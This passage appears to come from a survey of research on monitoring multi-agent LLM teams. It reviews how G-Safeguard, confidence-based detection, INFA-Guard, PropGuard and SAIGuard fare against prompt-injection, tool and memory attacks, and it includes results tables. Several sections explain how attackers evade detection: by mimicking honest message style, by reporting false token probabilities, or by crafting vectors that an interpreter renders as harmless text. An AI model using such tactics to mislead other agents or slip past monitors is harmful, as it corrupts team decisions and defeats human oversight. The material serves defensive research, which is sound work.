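Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on conversations between agents that used GPT-4o-mini, then tested it on five language models. They used three kinds of attack:

- In *prompt injection*, some agents receive instructions to spread wrong answers to questions about common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics.
- In a *tool attack*, an agent uses an external tool whose output contains malicious instructions.
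- In a *memory attack*, somebody has placed false records in an agent's memory.

An agent with false memories may report its conclusions sincerely. In the terms used for robot teams, someone else's malice has made it faulty.

The main measure is the *attack success rate*, the percentage of agents that give a wrong or harmful response. It includes honest mistakes, so it can be well above zero before the agents exchange anything. The table gives the rate after three rounds on random graphs, without and then with G-Safeguard. The prompt injection used common-sense questions from the CSQA collection.

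| Model | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.2 → 29.4 | 26.2 → 3.3 | 14.6 → 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 → 21.6 | 3.3 → 4.2 | 16.4 → 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6 → 36.8 | 65.0 → 53.3 | 44.7 → 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41.1 → 27.2 | 17.5 → 24.2 | 41.5 → 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 → 32.2 | 50.0 → 26.7 | 31.3 → 12.1 |

The monitor worked well against prompt injection. The rate among DeepSeek-V3 agents was 23.8% before any exchange, and it rose to 76.3% without the monitor but only to 32.2% with it. Results for chains, trees and stars were similar.

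Tool attacks were less predictable. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it on all four kinds of graph. With DeepSeek-V3, G-Safeguard made no difference in a chain but reduced the attacks' success rate from 67.9% to 25.0% in a star. One possible reason for the failures is that G-Safeguard sometimes silenced honest agents whose messages would have corrected the others.

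Attacks on agents solving school mathematics problems mostly failed, even without a defence. Among GPT-4o agents in a chain, 14.2% gave wrong answers at first and 10.8% did after three rounds with the attackers. An agent that receives a calculation can check its steps, which a robot can't do with a report about a room it has never seen.

Wang and colleagues also applied a monitor trained on teams of eight agents to larger teams without retraining it. After three rounds, it reduced the attack success rate from 50.8% to 11.5% with 65 agents and from 22.8% to 2.2% with 80 agents. They acknowledge that by the time the monitor identifies an attacker, that agent has already misled others.

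### When misleading messages look normal

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, argue that these attackers were easy to recognise because they wrote long, insistent arguments while honest agents exchanged short statements about the task. A detector could score well by learning this difference in style, but it would then miss an attacker that wrote like the honest agents.

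To measure how well the two kinds of message separate, Zhang and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{Sep}(c) = \Pr\big[\operatorname{dist}(h_a, \mathcal{S}_B) \ge c\big],$$

where $h_a$ is the embedding of a random misleading message, $\mathcal{S}_B$ contains the embeddings that honest messages can have, and dist is the distance to the nearest of these. If four misleading messages lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 from the nearest honest one, Sep(0.5) is one half.

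They then prove that misleading messages can get through if they are close enough to honest ones. Suppose that a detector accepts any message with a score of at least 0, that all honest messages score at least $\gamma$, and that the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. The detector then accepts every message within $\gamma/L$ of an honest one. With $\gamma$ = 2 and *L* = 4, this distance is 0.5, so the first two of the four misleading messages pass. Training on obvious attacks tends to make $\gamma$ large, because the detector's boundary doesn't have to be close to the honest messages to exclude those attacks.

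Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks to see whether a message so close to an honest one can still do harm, which the proof doesn't show. In two of them, the attacker kept its messages close to normal ones. In the third, it got the honest agents to disagree with one another, which made the normal messages vary more.

Under the obvious attack used in earlier studies, the average distance between an attacker's message and an honest one was 0.236. The average was 0.198 between honest agents that disagreed and 0.114 between those that agreed. Under one of the new attacks, the attacker's distance fell to 0.156, slightly below the 0.162 between honest agents that disagreed. A detector that uses distance to remove such an attacker risks removing an honest dissenter too, much as voting and trimming rules suppressed the only robot that had seen a survivor.

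### Using the model's own uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues propose looking at how a message was produced as well as what it says. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every token *v* it could write next. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. The defence averages the highest entropies in a message and converts a high average into a low confidence score. It then either withholds messages with low confidence or shows the score to the receivers and tells them to discount uncertain messages.

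The table gives the team's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three new attacks. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and BBH tests logical reasoning. GUARDIAN (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) is another graph-based monitor that also tracks how the conversation changes over time.

| Model and task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence |
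|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 65.0 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 32.6 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.2 | 58.6 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH | 67.0 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 79.0 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, BBH | 88.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 76.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
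| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 93.2 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 82.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BBH | 73.0 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Confidence gave the best result in all nine cases, although with the smaller Llama model it recovered only part of the loss. The paper's title overstates the failure of G-Safeguard, which still helped with school mathematics on all three models. It made almost no difference on MMLU, and on BBH it lowered the Llama team's accuracy from 38.3% to 23.3%.

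The confidence and embedding signals both become less accurate at telling attackers from honest agents as the honest agents start to repeat the attacker's claims. The confidence signal scored 0.83 in the first round, apparently on the AUC-ROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.55 by the third. The embedding signal fell from 0.60 to 0.50 over the same rounds. When the defence withheld uncertain messages from the start, the confidence signal still scored 0.75 in the third round. A defence therefore has to act early, before the attacker's claims have spread.

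Confidence scores also have weaknesses. The attackers in these tests were ordinary language models that had been told to argue for a wrong answer, which may be why they were uncertain. An agent that sincerely believes a false record in its memory might show no uncertainty. The defence also needs the sender's token probabilities, and a malicious member that runs its own model could report false ones. The new attacks were designed to get past embeddings rather than the confidence score, so an adversary who knows the defence, like the omniscient one that Mitchell and colleagues trained against their filter, might do better.

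### Treating misled agents differently from attackers

G-Safeguard learns to find the original attackers. But once an attacker has convinced its neighbours, cutting the attacker's links doesn't correct their answers. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such neighbours *infected*, meaning that no attacker controls them and that they answered correctly at first but now answer wrongly.

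Zhou and colleagues tested how much infected agents matter by letting attackers take part in only one round. They compared a team where they dealt only with the attackers to one where they also dealt with the infected agents. When the infected agents remained, the attack success rate in the third round was 11 percentage points higher for memory attacks and 30 percentage points higher for tool attacks.

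INFA-Guard gives each agent one probability of being an attacker and another of being infected. Its input includes the change in an agent's embedding since the previous round, because an agent that has just been persuaded tends to write something different from before. The detector also uses the communication graph, since an infected agent must have picked up the error from a neighbour. If all the neighbours look honest, either the agent is not infected or one of the neighbours has been misjudged. Training therefore penalises the detector for reporting an infected agent with no suspicious neighbour.

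INFA-Guard keeps the links between agents, so a team arranged in a chain stays connected. It replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and it uses a language model to remove misleading content from the replies of infected agents. If the detector replaces an honest specialist by mistake, the team loses whatever only that agent knew, and the copied agent gets an extra vote.

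On random graphs, the attack success rates after three rounds were as follows.

| Model and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt injection (CSQA) | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool attack | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, memory attack | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompt injection (CSQA) | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, tool attack | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
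| Qwen3 235B, memory attack | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

Averaged across the tests, including those on general knowledge and mathematics, INFA-Guard's rates were about 33 points lower than with no defence and 6 points lower than with G-Safeguard. AgentSafe, which controls what agents may send and store, did better against tool attacks with Qwen3 235B, reducing them to 0.3%. INFA-Guard also needs labelled examples of both attackers and infected agents, and like G-Safeguard it must observe at least one round before it can act.

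### Testing the monitors again

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and INFA-Guard alongside its own new system, using five attacks on each of four kinds of graph. INFA-Guard had a lower attack success rate than G-Safeguard in 12 of the 20 combinations, the same rate in two and a higher rate in six. On average, its rate was only 1.6 points lower. It did clearly better against memory attacks but slightly worse on mathematics, where Yan and colleagues used harder problems than Zhou and colleagues had.

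PropGuard had the lowest rate in all 20 combinations. It lets the conversation run for three rounds and then reconstructs how the error spread. A small graph network gives every answer in every round a risk score. A trained language model starts from the riskiest answers and follows the links to other suspicious ones. Another model decides which of these are harmful and whether the problem came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. The system then corrects the earliest harmful steps and reruns everything that depended on them.

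The model that follows the links was trained only on random graphs but also worked on the others. On common-sense questions, the attack success rate was 16% to 21% across all four graphs, compared with 25% to 27% for G-Safeguard. When Yan and colleagues cut links instead of correcting the source, the team's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. These results hold across kinds of graph but give little evidence about other models, because all the agents in the main comparison used GPT-4o-mini. The team-level percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 questions per combination, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

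Research groups also got quite different results for the same monitor, G-Safeguard. The table shows its effect in four studies, all with GPT-4o-mini on random graphs after three rounds.

| Study | Prompt injection (CSQA) | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54.2 → 29.4 | 26.2 → 3.3 | 14.6 → 11.1 |
| Pan and colleagues | 38.0 → 18.7 | 32.4 → 6.2 | 27.0 → 3.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 59.3 → 31.7 | 67.5 → 13.1 | 38.3 → 18.0 |
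| Yan and colleagues | 44.7 → 27.3 | 48.3 → 25.3 | 45.7 → 18.3 |

G-Safeguard helped in every case, but tool attacks still succeeded between 3% and 25% of the time. Even without a defence, the same type of memory attack succeeded three times as often in one study as in another. The wording of the attack and the choice of questions apparently matter a lot, so a figure from one study doesn't reliably predict how well G-Safeguard will work in another team.

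Pan and colleagues also tested a detector that learns only from honest conversations, as the Gaussian-process filter did. It averages all the agents' embeddings to represent the topic of the conversation and flags the agents furthest from that average. Its AUC-ROC was between 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 for G-Safeguard. However, like Murimi's detector, it was given the number of agents to flag, which was always three. If most of the team had been misled, the average would also represent the false claim, and the remaining honest agents would look unusual.

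Rerunning a conversation or cutting links can't undo what an agent has already done with a tool, such as sending private data to a stranger. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks messages before delivery. A graph network estimates how each message would change the state of every agent and of the whole team, and the system blocks or regenerates any message whose predicted effect differs too much from those in honest conversations. Averaged over four kinds of attack and four kinds of graph, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 34.6% without a defence. SAIGuard also did better than the other methods in further tests with Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.2. But it too looks for departures from normal conversation, and Shi and colleagues did not test it against the attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed to look normal.

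Most of the evidence on these monitors comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024, and none comes from the strongest models of 2026. Those models may be harder to persuade, but they may also write more convincing lies.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

A common test uses a team of eight agents, three of them attackers. In the Byzantine generals problem, a group with three traitors needs at least ten members to guarantee agreement. A simple majority vote needs fewer, because five honest agents outvote three attackers as long as all five vote for the right answer. An honest agent votes for a wrong answer either because it made a mistake or because it was persuaded.

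Attackers often persuaded the other agents. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the majority of an undefended GPT-4o-mini team answered only 41.7% of common-sense questions correctly under attack, compared with 16.7% for a team using the much larger Qwen3 235B. With INFA-Guard, these figures rose to 76.7% and 86.7%. But the majority of the Qwen3 agents resisted tool attacks in 86.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for GPT-4o-mini, so the larger model wasn't more easily misled in general.

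Zhang and colleagues measured how often the group's final decision was the wrong answer that the attacker wanted. They used Llama 3.1 8B and varied the number of links.

| Communication graph | Decisions steered by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Random, 10% of possible links | 16% |
| Chain | 18% |
| Star | 22% |
| Random, 50% of possible links | 28% |
| Random, 90% of possible links | 41% |
| Fully connected | 48% |

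In a fully connected team, the attack succeeded almost half the time. Extra links can help honest agents agree when they use the trimming rule of LeBlanc and colleagues, but language models don't follow such a rule. Each extra link gives the attacker, and every agent it has already convinced, another chance to persuade others.

These figures measure whether a team gets the right answer, not whether its members agree. A majority vote produces a decision even if three of the eight members still object. A team also agrees completely when the misleading member has persuaded everyone, so agreement alone doesn't show whether a lie has succeeded.

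### Exchanging internal vectors instead of text

A language model computes with vectors and converts them to words only for output. A model that receives the words converts them back to vectors. Two models can skip both conversions by exchanging vectors directly, which may be faster and preserve details that words would leave out.

This removes much of what text-based defences depend on. G-Safeguard and its successors need text to embed, the confidence score needs token probabilities, and INFA-Guard repairs replies by having a language model rewrite them. An operator also can no longer read the messages.

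A team of language models that exchange vectors resembles a robot team. If designers train the sender and the receiver together, a self-interested member could learn to send misleading vectors, as one did in the coverage experiment. A graph network could monitor the vectors, since it already takes vectors as input. It would probably need separate training for each pair of models, because each model encodes information differently.

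Another option is to train an interpreter, like the one Blumenkamp and Prorok used, to translate the vectors into text that people and existing filters can check. But an attacker that knew the interpreter could look for vectors that translate into harmless text and still mislead the receiver.
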